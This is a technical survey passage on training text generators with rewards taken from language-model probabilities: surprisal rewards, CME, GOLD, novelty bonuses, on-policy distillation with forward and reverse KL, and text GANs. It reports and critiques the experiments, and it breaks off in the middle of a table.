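*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) confirmed this for translation, using a search guaranteed to find the most probable output. Beam search missed that output for more than half of the sentences, and the output it missed was often the empty translation. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) extended the exact search to models with seven billion parameters. For LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts.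 For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the same model fine-tuned on complete responses, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Outputs that weren't empty could still be useless. LLaMA's, for example, often repeated the prompt.

Yoshida and colleagues show that even a perfect model would have the same problem. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. The good abstracts share almost all the probability, but there are so many of them that each one gets very little. A bad output is the most probable text unless the fraction of bad examples is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. For a simple sentence with only 20 good translations, the bad fraction could be as high as a third before a bad output became the most probable. Their measurements fit this argument. The empty output was more often the most probable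 one for longer source sentences, which have more valid translations, even though its probability fell with length.

Scoring by average surprisal per token, instead of the total, removes the advantage of short text but not of repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives the next recurrence a higher probability, so a loop has a very low average surprisal. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trace repetitive output to repetition in the training text. The two correlated strongly, and repetitive output fell sharply when the researchers randomly hid repeated words from the model's attention during training.

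Low surprisal is still a useful signal because many errors are improbable. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of this collection makes about ten spelling mistakes per sampled story, while its most probable story has none. (They put the chance of a clean sample at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled. The chance of no mistakes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.) Moving the generator partway towards probable text removes scattered errors like these, but training it to produce only the most probable text risks short or repetitive output.

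Ordinary sampling rarely reaches that string. Training on the score searches for it, but slowly, because an update can only reinforce text that the generator has sampled. Researchers who optimise for low surprisal therefore tend to add a measure to discourage repetition. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) steer a text generator towards low perplexity under a 1.5-billion-parameter model during generation, without training the generator. They also steer by the entropy of the tokens within each text, which is low when the text loops. This entropy is a property of a single text, unlike H(p), which measures the variety of everything the generator writes.

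### Cross-Model Entropy

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) train generators on this kind of score using CME, a modified version of GRPO. Each token's reward is the log of the probability that a frozen scorer from another model family gives it, given the prompt and the preceding text. CME samples eight answers to each prompt and calculates advantages separately at each token position instead of once per answer, so the twelfth token of one answer is compared with the twelfth tokens of the others.

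Because advantages average zero at every position, long answers aren't penalized for their length, and the tendency towards empty answers largely disappears. But comparing tokens by position is crude, because the twelfth token may begin a sentence in one answer and finish a name in another, and those differ in surprisal for reasons unrelated to quality. A token also gets no credit for making the later text more or less predictable. Gorbett and Shirazi call the token-level reward a heuristic and also give a version that uses one average per answer.

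The generator and the scorer usually divide text into tokens differently, so CME divides the surprisal of each scorer token among the generator's tokens in proportion to the characters they share. Suppose the generator writes "unhappiness" as "un" and "happiness", while the scorer divides it into "unhappi" and "ness", with surprisals of 3.5 and 0.4. Two of the seven characters in "unhappi" belong to "un", which receives 2/7 of 3.5, or 1.0. The token "happiness" receives the remaining 2.5 plus 0.4, or 2.9. The word's total surprisal is still 3.9, however the generator divides it.

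In the main experiments, gemma-3n-E4B-it, an instruction-tuned Google model, scored text from small generators of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Gorbett and Shirazi took the training prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference data set, and discarded its answers and ratings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each trained generator's answers to 805 test prompts with those of the model it started from. The table gives the trained generator's win rate, averaged over the two judges, with a tie counted as half a win.

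| Starting model | Win rate after CME training |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4% |
| OLMo-2-1B, fine-tuned on instructions | 61.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5% |

With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends at most 3.5 points either way. The gains for the first four models exceed 3.5 points, but those for the last two do not, so the last two are weak evidence that CME improves a model already tuned to follow instructions. Ties make the true error somewhat smaller, but variation between training runs would add to it.

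Gorbett and Shirazi also report that CME matches DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They base this on a 44.0% win rate against a DPO-trained version of the same OLMo model. That is more than three standard errors below 50%, so the judges clearly preferred the DPO version. The starting model already won 40.8% against DPO, so CME added 3.2 points. An indirect comparison supports the claim better, with CME winning 36.2% against a third model, Gemma-3-1B-it, and DPO winning 37.6%. CME achieved these results without using any preference labels.

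To test how much of the improvement depends on the scorer, Gorbett and Shirazi trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a randomly initialised scorer, whose probabilities contain no information about language. The trained generator still beat the starting model 55.8% of the time. With trained scorers, the win rate was between 59.2% and 70.0%, generally higher for larger scorers, and it was 63.0% when the generator's own starting model was the scorer. So the scorer's knowledge of language matters, but part of the gain comes from something else in the training. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain why a random scorer has any effect, since it scales up even tiny, meaningless differences to full-sized advantages, but it doesn't explain why the effect is an improvement. Earlier work that Gorbett and Shirazi cite found that Qwen maths models improve when trained on random rewards, while Llama and OLMo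 models do not. Their control used only a Qwen generator, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in the other model families came from the scorer.

Some of the trained models' losses show that the score can miss false statements. Asked for the capital of Australia, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered "Canberra" and stopped. After CME training, it added that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. Both additions are false, but similar sentences often follow the name of a capital, so a scorer that measures only predictability is unlikely to penalize them.

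The largest uncertainty is what longer training would do. Gorbett and Shirazi note that their objective is reverse KL to the scorer "up to a generator-entropy term". In the three-text example, leaving out that term changes the best generator's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 1, 0 and 0. They rely on a KL penalty to limit drift towards the scorer, but the paper's appendix gives that penalty a weight of zero. The appendix also lists a smaller scorer, gemma-3-1b-it, than the main text does. It describes one pass over 5,000 prompts, or about 310 updates of 16 prompts each. If the appendix is right, little besides the short run kept the generators from approaching the scorer's most predictable text. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse and say that they did not test long runs. Their evaluation could easily have missed a partial collapse, because it couldn't measure variety. It used only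 one answer per prompt, generated by taking the most probable token at each step.

### GOLD: scoring only human text

Six years earlier, Pang and He had used a likelihood-trained model's probabilities as a reward while avoiding degenerate text altogether. Their method, GOLD, starts with two copies of a likelihood-trained model. It freezes one as the scorer and continues training the other as the generator, using only the human-written references and never scoring the generator's own output.

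Each update multiplies the ordinary likelihood step for a reference token by the probability the generator currently gives that token and by the sum of the scorer's rewards for that token and the next few. If the generator gives one reference token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.02, the first counts thirty times as much, leaving aside the rewards and a minimum weight that Pang and He sometimes impose. Training therefore gives most weight to the parts of human text that the models already predict well and little to the rest, which may include unusual phrasing and mistakes.

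Every text in training comes from a person, so the generator gets no reward for an empty answer or a loop. Pang and He say their reward would be unsuitable for the generator's own samples and cite the empty translations as the reason. CME applies a similar reward to its generator's own samples, so it depends more on its position-by-position comparison, its starting point and its short training.

GOLD improved on likelihood training in all four tasks that Pang and He tested. With the pretrained model BART, BLEU on question writing rose from 20.68 to 21.98, and ROUGE-2 on news summaries rose from 21.28 to 22.09. In 200 human comparisons of the questions, raters preferred GOLD's in 38.0% of cases and the likelihood-trained model's in 28.5%, with the rest tied. These results come from the version of GOLD that used the scorer's probability as the reward instead of its log, so a single improbable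 word lowered the total reward less.

As with CME, some of the gain did not come from the scorer. With an older model, BLEU on question writing was 14.23 after likelihood training and 16.10 after GOLD. Giving every human reference the same reward, without a scorer, raised BLEU to 14.96. On news summaries, the uniform reward made almost no difference, and most of the improvement came from the scorer.

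GOLD also made generators worse at predicting human text. The older model's perplexity on unseen human questions rose from 29 to 158, because it had learned to give some phrasings very low probability. Pang and He consider this acceptable for translation or summarisation, where a user generally wants one good output, but concede that it could be a problem in creative writing.

### Rewarding high surprisal

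A developer who wants less predictable text can reverse the sign and reward surprisal, −log q(y). If the reward has no other term, the optimum is the text to which the scorer assigns the lowest probability. That is the third of the three texts above, but a real generator can also write noise, which scores higher, and longer noise scores higher still.

A KL penalty helps only when it is strong. If the reference model is also the scorer, the optimal generator gives each text y a probability proportional to q(y)^(1−1/β), where β is the penalty's weight. At β = 2 this is the square root of q, which gives the three texts probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. At β = 1 every text is equally probable, and at smaller β the least probable text under q becomes the most probable. If all possible hundred-token strings were equally probable, nearly all the generated text would be gibberish.

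Holtzman and colleagues found that even unmodified samples from GPT-2 were more surprising than human text, as measured by perplexity, and were often incoherent. Each improbable token rarely appears, but there are tens of thousands of them, and together they appear too often. The researchers proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. By adjusting that total, they could match the perplexity of human text, which they argue is a better goal than minimizing perplexity.

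An original solution and a meaningless one can have the same surprisal, so a reward for surprisal needs some other test of quality. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) use a program that checks answers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and gave a novelty bonus only for correct solutions, aiming to counter the loss of variety that often accompanies score-based training.

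The bonus measures surprisal under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If it used the current generator instead, a style of solution would stop counting as novel once the generator had learned it, so the bonus for the same solution would change during training. The solutions run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them highly predictable, so average surprisal hardly differs between solutions. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore average surprisal over only the 100 most surprising tokens in each solution, which makes the differences 10 to 15 times larger.

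The method then normalises this figure among the correct solutions to the same puzzle, as GRPO does with scores. If three correct solutions have averages of 6, 7 and 8, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The method limits these values to the range −2 to 2 and multiplies them by 0.1, so the rewards change by −0.12, 0 and 0.12. A wrong solution gets no bonus, however surprising it is. Full correctness adds at least 1 to the underlying reward, so even the most predictable correct solution outscores every wrong one.

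Maniparambil and colleagues tested the model on 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems, none of which resembled its puzzles, with 32 attempts at each. The model solved 36 problems at least once with the bonus, compared with 29 without it. The success rate of a single attempt barely changed, from 2.8% to 3.2%, so the bonus mostly spread successes over more problems.

Seven problems is a small difference. Both models solved 20 of the problems, only the bonus model solved another 16, and only the other model solved another 9. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The result also comes from the checkpoint that did best on mathematics. On an easier set of olympiad problems, the bonus model did slightly worse, 71% against 73%. On one of the four puzzle types it was trained on, it scored 46%, against 79.5% without the bonus.

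There is clearer evidence that the bonus changed how the model reasons. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut the number of tentative ideas the model proposed per solution from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number it abandoned from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus brought these back to 1.2 and 0.41. It is less certain that this explains the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, since it proposed an idea and then abandoned it in just 3 of its 24 successful attempts at them.

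In smaller pilot runs, a plain entropy bonus and the novelty bonus both reached a peak of 28% of problems solved. Performance with the entropy bonus declined after the fifth training step, while the run with the novelty bonus remained stable through step 20. The pilots used fewer puzzle types and shorter solutions, and Maniparambil and colleagues did not repeat the comparison at full scale.

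## A teacher model that scores each token of the student's text

On-policy distillation uses a stronger language model, the teacher, to score every token that a generator writes. Papers on the method call the generator the student. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token of that answer in the same context. Each token's reward is:

```
reward = log p_teacher − log p_student
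```

Suppose the student samples a token it gave a probability of 0.4. If the teacher gives that token 0.1, the reward is log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39, and the update makes the token less probable. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is log(0.8/0.4) = +0.69, and the update makes it more probable.

Subtracting log p_student from log p_teacher adds the entropy term that Cross-Model Entropy leaves out. The average reward over the tokens the student might write next is then minus the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which is highest when the student matches the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's October 2025 report *On-Policy Distillation* presents the method as a one-line change to reinforcement learning code that already has a KL penalty, with the teacher replacing the reference model.

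### Compared with teacher-written text and with a single score

Ordinary distillation trains the student to maximize the likelihood of text that the teacher wrote, so it suffers from exposure bias. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student in contexts it generates itself.

Reinforcement learning with one score per answer also uses the student's own text, but only a per-token reward can penalize the one invented fact in a summary without penalizing the good clauses. The per-token reward also takes little compute, because the teacher processes the text in a single pass without generating anything and can score an unfinished answer.

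Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a small student model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a much bigger model that answers correctly, gives the largest penalties to tokens that begin the phrases leading to the student's mistake. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it. The reward measures whether each token is a likely next step, not whether the answer is right.

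### From MiniLLM and GKD to wide use

Two methods from 2023 established the approach for language models. MiniLLM minimised reverse KL on text the student wrote. GKD, or generalized knowledge distillation, mixed student-written text with a fixed collection and let users choose the divergence. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) later varied GKD's mixture for a student with 1.7 billion parameters. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 64.5% when half the training text came from the student and 67.2% when all of it did.

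On-policy distillation spread widely from 2025. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, DeepSeek-v4, MiMo-v2 and GLM-5 among the models whose developers used it. A large part of the appeal is that it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the Qwen team's figures for a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

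Thinking Machines Lab then tried to reproduce the result. It started with an eight-billion-parameter student that scored 60% after likelihood training on 400,000 teacher-written answers, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The lab estimated that reaching 70% with further likelihood training would have taken nine times as much computation, or thirty times as much if it included generating the teacher's answers. Nobody ran that longer training, so the estimate assumes that the trend continues to two million prompts.

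These figures also leave out the computation needed to produce the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a teacher with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the original model. The student caught up with the teacher in under 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less computation. That saving applies only to copying the skill, which the teacher first had to learn through reinforcement learning.

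A teacher can also restore a skill a model has lost. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, the model's accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then raised instruction following to 83% and accuracy on the documents to 41%.

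Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. A student can't improve its score by going beyond the teacher, whereas it can with a scorer that rewards ever more predictable text. But the teacher's probabilities are a proxy for quality, and can be a poor one on text the teacher would never have generated.

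### When the teacher is uncertain

The teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token in some contexts and spreads it over many in others. Jin and colleagues argue that the reward is unstable where the probability is spread out. They first tested this in a toy problem with 80 tokens and no context, using one teacher that concentrated its probability on a few tokens and another that spread it more widely. The student could sample only from its own ten most probable tokens, which was meant to imitate limited capacity. At each step, it sampled one token, and the update changed that token's logit in proportion to the reward.

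During training, the student's most probable token changed an average of 7.3 times with the concentrated teacher and 84.0 times with the other teacher. With the other teacher, the student's ten most probable tokens never stabilized.

The restriction to ten tokens probably explains much of this. The student's ten probabilities add up to 1, while the teacher spreads its probability so widely that any ten tokens total far less than 1, so the average reward is negative even for the best possible student. Since each update changes only the sampled token, training tends to push tokens down until others replace them in the top ten. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary doesn't have this problem, so the toy result is weak evidence about real training.

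The measurements on language models are more convincing. Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student and recorded the entropy of each model's next-token distribution at each position on competition problems. The student's predictions ended up more certain than the teacher's. Entropy was at least 1 at 6.8% of the student's tokens, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's. An even choice among three words has an entropy slightly above 1.

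Their remedy keeps the usual reward everywhere and adds forward KL at positions where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, which is roughly 15–20% of tokens. They averaged results over six mathematics tests, with eight attempts per problem:

| Student size | Gain in accuracy per attempt | Gain in problems solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 1.16 points | 1.37 points |
| 1.7 billion | 0.99 points | 2.39 points |
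| 4 billion | 1.80 points | 5.05 points |

The pattern fits the diagnosis, since a student whose output is more varied should benefit most from several attempts. But the largest gain depends on few problems. Three of the six tests have only 30 or 40 questions, and seven extra problems solved on those three account for about two thirds of the 5.05 points. Adding an entropy bonus instead kept the student's entropy about as high but worked less well, and the student matched the teacher's distribution less closely at the uncertain positions.

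### Text that has already gone wrong

Suppose a student working out 12 × 12 + 6 mistakenly writes "12 × 12 = 124, so the total is 130". After "124,", a good teacher might give a score of 0.7 to "so", which continues from the error, and 0.3 to "wait", which begins a correction. Jiang and colleagues use the term prefix failure for cases like this, where almost no continuation can reach the right answer without going back. They argue that the teacher's scores then give poor guidance, for two reasons.

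One is that reverse KL gives little weight to tokens the student rarely writes. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive the gradient with respect to the student's raw number for a token, where p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities:

```
forward KL:  p_S − p_T
reverse KL:  p_S × [ log(p_S / p_T) − KL(student‖teacher) ]
```

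If the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.001 and "so" 0.999, forward KL pushes "wait" up with strength 0.299 and reverse KL with strength 0.006, about fifty times less. The reverse KL push shrinks to zero as the student's probability for the token approaches zero, which is why *D²-OPD* (2026) uses forward KL to teach tokens that are rare under the student. If training uses only sampled tokens, the student has to write "wait" before it can get any reward for it, and here it would do so about once in a thousand tries.

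The other reason is that the student's text continues unchanged whatever scores the teacher gives. The teacher may again give "wait" a high probability after "124, so", and then again after "124, so the". This repeatedly encourages the student to write "wait" but doesn't train it on what should follow, which is that 12 × 12 is 144. Jiang and colleagues concede that making the student more likely to write "wait" can still help if it can work out the correction itself.

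They propose having the teacher rewrite the student's whole answer and then distilling on the rewritten text, so that the contexts include the correction. In one version, the teacher is the student itself with a reference solution in its prompt. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 9 of 23 problems that it had previously failed in all 16 attempts, nearly double the best result from ordinary per-token training. This result supports the remedy, but the argument about prefix failure rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

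In a more direct test, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Correcting or Continuing?*) used a four-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student only on mathematics problems that were hard for it. The student's KL divergence from the teacher kept falling during training, an improvement by the teacher's measure, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell. A bug is an unlikely explanation, because the same training code raised a weaker student's accuracy on grade-school problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

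The evidence that on-policy distillation lowered accuracy is weaker than Yang and colleagues report. They count falls in all eight configurations, which would have a probability of 0.0078 if rises and falls were equally likely. But two of the eight did not use on-policy distillation: one used reinforcement learning without a teacher, and the other imitated reference solutions. For the remaining six, the probability is 0.031. This assumes the results are independent, but configurations compared against the same student share any error in its baseline. That error could be large, since the untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three evaluations. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. On-policy distillation plainly failed to help here, but how much harm it did is unclear. The hard problems also included some that the student solved up to three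 quarters of the time.

The choice of teacher may cause some of the difficulty. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, scoring higher than the student on benchmarks is not enough, because the teacher must also reason in a way compatible with the student's and have abilities that are new to the student.

Developers can also check whether a teacher's scores track correctness before using them for training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*. They kept a set of right and wrong student answers fixed and changed only the other material in the teacher's prompt. The scores agreed best with an automatic checker when the prompt included two of the student's successful attempts at the same problem and one failed attempt.

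### A better teacher that makes the student worse

Moving a student towards a better teacher can lower the quality of the student's output, even when there is no earlier text that could contain mistakes. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove this using three possible actions, which one can think of as three complete answers, with true rewards of 1, ½ and 0.

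| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Student's probability | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| log(teacher/student) | 1.79 | −2.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, minus its average of −0.77 | 2.56 | −1.43 | 1.03 |
| Change in student's probability | +0.128 | −0.643 | +0.515 |

The teacher's average reward is 0.30 + 0.05 × ½ = 0.325, and the student's is 0.05 + 0.45 × ½ = 0.275. The last row is the fifth row multiplied by the student's probabilities, and it gives the direction of a small step towards minimising reverse KL. After a step of size 0.1, the student's probabilities become about 0.063, 0.386 and 0.552, and its average reward falls to 0.256.

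The excellent answer has the largest advantage, but its probability rises only slightly because the student rarely writes it. The student writes the mediocre answer nine times as often as the teacher does, so the step sharply lowers that answer's probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer.

Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with forward KL, for which the corresponding step moves the student straight towards the teacher. The changes are then +0.25, −0.40 and +0.15, and the average reward rises. They prove that this happens whenever the teacher is better, under some conditions on what the student can represent. The proof also assumes a natural-gradient step, which adjusts for how the parameters map to probabilities, and the guarantee can fail for an ordinary gradient step. In this example, an ordinary step on the student's three raw numbers lowers the reward under both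 divergences, but more slowly under forward KL (0.052 per unit of step size) than under reverse KL (0.131).

The loss is also temporary if the teacher stays fixed, since with more training this student would match the teacher's distribution and earn the same reward, 0.325. The loss matters more if training stops early or the teacher keeps changing. Agrawal and colleagues study a teacher that is a copy of the student with extra feedback in its prompt, such as an error message or a correct solution, and that may be updated along with the student.

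A second example concerns credit for early decisions. The usual method rewards each token only for how well it matches the teacher, ignoring later disagreements that the token leads to. Thinking Machines Lab reports that counting later rewards did not improve results in practice. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem with three possible first actions, in which student and teacher differ only after action *a*. The usual update leaves each first action at a probability of 1/3, while an update that counts later disagreement lowers *a* to 1/5 and raises the other two to 2/5 each. The true reward goes to action *b*, so the expected reward is 2/5 with the second update and 1/3 with the usual one. But the teacher also chooses *b* 1/3 of the time, so the usual update has matched it. If the reward had gone to *a*, counting later disagreement would have made the student worse.

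The DistIL method uses forward cross-entropy and gives earlier tokens credit for later disagreement between the student and the teacher. On four science subjects, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with DistIL averaged 76.1% after five hours, against 73.0% for a reverse-KL method. DistIL changes both the loss and the credit assignment, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### Forward or reverse KL, and on whose text

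Researchers often use reverse KL with student-written text and forward KL with teacher-written text. This pairing suits training that uses one sampled token per position, because reverse KL is an average over the student's tokens and forward KL is an average over the teacher's. But if the teacher supplies its full distribution at every position, researchers can compute either divergence on either model's text.

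Piskorz and colleagues tested the effect of the divergence separately from the effect of the source of the training text. They distilled eight-billion-parameter Llama teachers into one-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, and also varied the learning rate. Forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending heavily on the learning rate. The best accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text, so students gained no clear advantage from training on their own text.

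Reverse KL worked better on text the student was likely to write, but the source of the text mattered little for forward KL. Student-written text also improved performance on harder versions of the arithmetic task under both divergences, although this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. Using student-written text with reverse KL also reduced how much of the teacher's style the student picked up incidentally.

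Jin and colleagues' results were slightly more favourable to reverse KL. On student-written text, it beat forward KL in accuracy per attempt on three of four mathematics tests, by at most 1.25 points. Reverse KL can therefore match or slightly beat forward KL on such text, but these experiments give no reason to expect a large or reliable advantage.

In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, how well a student kept its old abilities depended much more on the learning rate than on the source of the training text. Average performance on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. These results also count against the idea that training a student on its own text protects its old abilities. Comparisons that credit this on-policy training with less forgetting may partly reflect a lower learning rate.

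Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, compare student-written and teacher-written text mathematically. They ask how many texts a learner needs to find a student whose reverse KL is close to the lowest available, even if no available student matches the teacher exactly. If the teacher reveals its full distribution, both sources of text allow equally good guarantees. If it reveals only the probability of the token actually written, as in Thinking Machines Lab's method, student-written text can require far more examples. This is because a token the student never writes gets no score, even if the teacher gives it a high probability, whereas the teacher's own text contains such tokens.

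Full feedback doesn't guarantee success either. Liu and colleagues construct a case with two candidate students, one nearly perfect and one poor. The poor student often reaches a context that the good one would handle badly but almost never reach. If training starts with the poor student, that student generates all the training text, the good one scores worse on it, and the learner keeps the poor one. Common objectives fail in this case, whether they use forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture. The remedy is to give less weight to contexts that the candidate being evaluated would rarely reach.

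Reverse KL also requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Forward cross-entropy needs only samples of the teacher's text, as does adversarial distillation, which trains a discriminator to supply the score.

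## Scorers trained to tell generated text from human text

A discriminator is a scorer trained to tell generated text from text written by people or a teacher model. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the generator writes a batch of texts, and an update adjusts the discriminator to separate them from human ones. In the second, the generator writes another batch, and a policy-gradient update raises the probability of the texts that the discriminator scored highly. As the generator improves, the differences the discriminator relied on disappear, and further training adjusts it to detect others. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014 and first used successfully for images, work the same way.

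### What the score measures

Let h(y) be the probability of text y in human writing, p(y) its probability under the generator, and D(y) the discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is human, when half of the texts it receives are. The usual training objective for the discriminator is to maximise:

```
Σ h(y) log D(y) + Σ p(y) log(1 − D(y))
```

Each text has its own term, so an ideal discriminator sets the derivative for each one to zero. That requires h(y)/D(y) = p(y)/(1 − D(y)), which gives:

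```
D(y) = h(y) / ( h(y) + p(y) )
log( D(y) / (1 − D(y)) ) = log h(y) − log p(y)
```

The left side of the last line is the log-odds. Its average over the generator's own text is −KL(p‖h), so a generator rewarded with the log-odds minimises reverse KL to human text. This doesn't require computing h(y), because the discriminator estimates the ratio from samples.

This is the same reward as in on-policy distillation, except that human text replaces the teacher and the whole text gets one score. The reward includes −log p(y), so a text scores lower the more often the generator writes it.

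The table gives an example with three possible texts.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Generator's probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ideal discriminator, D | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Log-odds | 0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |

An update based on these scores raises the probability of text 1 and lowers that of text 3. If the discriminator is retrained as this happens, the scores shrink, reaching zero for every text once the generator matches human text. If the discriminator stays frozen, text 1 keeps its score of 0.92 and the highest-scoring generator writes only text 1. A KL penalty can prevent this. If an ideal discriminator is trained to tell human text from the reference model's text and then frozen, the earlier formula for the optimum with a penalty of weight 1 gives p_ref(y) × h(y)/p_ref(y), which equals h(y). With a much smaller weight,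 the optimal generator again favours the text with the largest ratio.

Some methods use D or log D as the reward instead of the log-odds. An unrestricted generator has the same endpoint, because either reward has the same value for every text only when p = h.

### The first text GANs

An image GAN passes gradients through the discriminator to the generator, which can then make a pixel slightly darker. Tokens are discrete, so a text generator can't adjust them slightly in the same way. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead trained the generator with REINFORCE, using the discriminator's score as the reward.

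SeqGAN's discriminator could score only finished texts. To estimate a reward for each token, SeqGAN took the text up to that token, had the generator complete it several times and averaged the discriminator's scores for these completions, called rollouts. If four completions of "The cat sat" score 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, "sat" gets a reward of 0.3. This is slow because, with four rollouts per token, a twenty-token text needs 76 extra completions, four for each token except the last, which finishes the text.

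In one test, Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network in place of a human writer so that they could compute exact probabilities. The average surprisal of generated text under this network was 9.04 after likelihood training and 8.74 after SeqGAN, compared with 10.31 for random tokens. In another test, seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged whether poems were written by people, with twenty poems from each source. They said this of 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of those from a likelihood-trained generator and 60% of the real ones.

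The results depended heavily on the training schedule. When the generator received many updates for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind the generator and its scores became misleading. Training was more stable when the discriminator was updated on several fresh sets of generated text after every round of generator training.

Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018), in *MaskGAN*, deleted parts of human texts, had the generator fill the gaps and trained the discriminator to score each token directly. The discriminator's input also had to mark which words came from the original. Given only "the director director guided the series", the discriminator could not identify which "director" was wrong, since the original could have been "the associate director guided the series" or "the director expertly guided the series". They also trained a value function, which cut the variance of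 the gradient estimates by a factor of about ten.

Filling gaps also makes the discriminator's task harder, which Fedus and colleagues considered an advantage. A discriminator that easily recognises all generated text may give every sample a near-zero probability of being human-written, so its scores barely show which samples are better.

Raters compared 40-word film reviews from MaskGAN with those from a likelihood-trained version. They preferred MaskGAN's in 44.3% of comparisons and the other version's in 18.3%. But the generated text became less varied, with the share of distinct four-word sequences in news snippets falling from 92.6% to 88.2%. The generator also became much worse at predicting human text, with its perplexity rising from less than 100 before adversarial training to 400. Fedus and colleagues acknowledged some mode collapse, in which a generator produces only part of the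 range of text it was trained on.

Ke, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ARAML*, blamed the instability of text GANs on training with the generator's own samples, which usually get low scores even after careful pretraining. ARAML takes human sentences and replaces a few words with others that a language model finds likely. It then trains the generator on these edited sentences with the likelihood loss, weighting each by exp(D), where D is the discriminator's score. The discriminator's targets are 1 for real text and 0 for generated text, so a sentence scored 1 gets only about 2.7 times the weight of one scored 0. Ke and colleagues report more stable training and better results than earlier text GANs. However, GANs were originally meant to avoid exposure bias by having the generator learn from its own text, which ARAML no longer does.

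### Comparing quality and variety across temperatures

A generator that repeats one good sentence can do well on a test of quality alone. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) argued that earlier papers had mistaken such a loss of variety for progress. Its comparison relied on temperature, a number that divides the generator's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature of 0.5, for example, has the same effect as squaring the next-token probabilities and rescaling them. Lower temperatures usually produce better but less varied text, without further training.

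On SeqGAN's test with the stand-in writer, lowering the temperature of a likelihood-trained generator easily beat the published GAN results:

| Generator | Surprisal under the stand-in writer |
| --- | --- |
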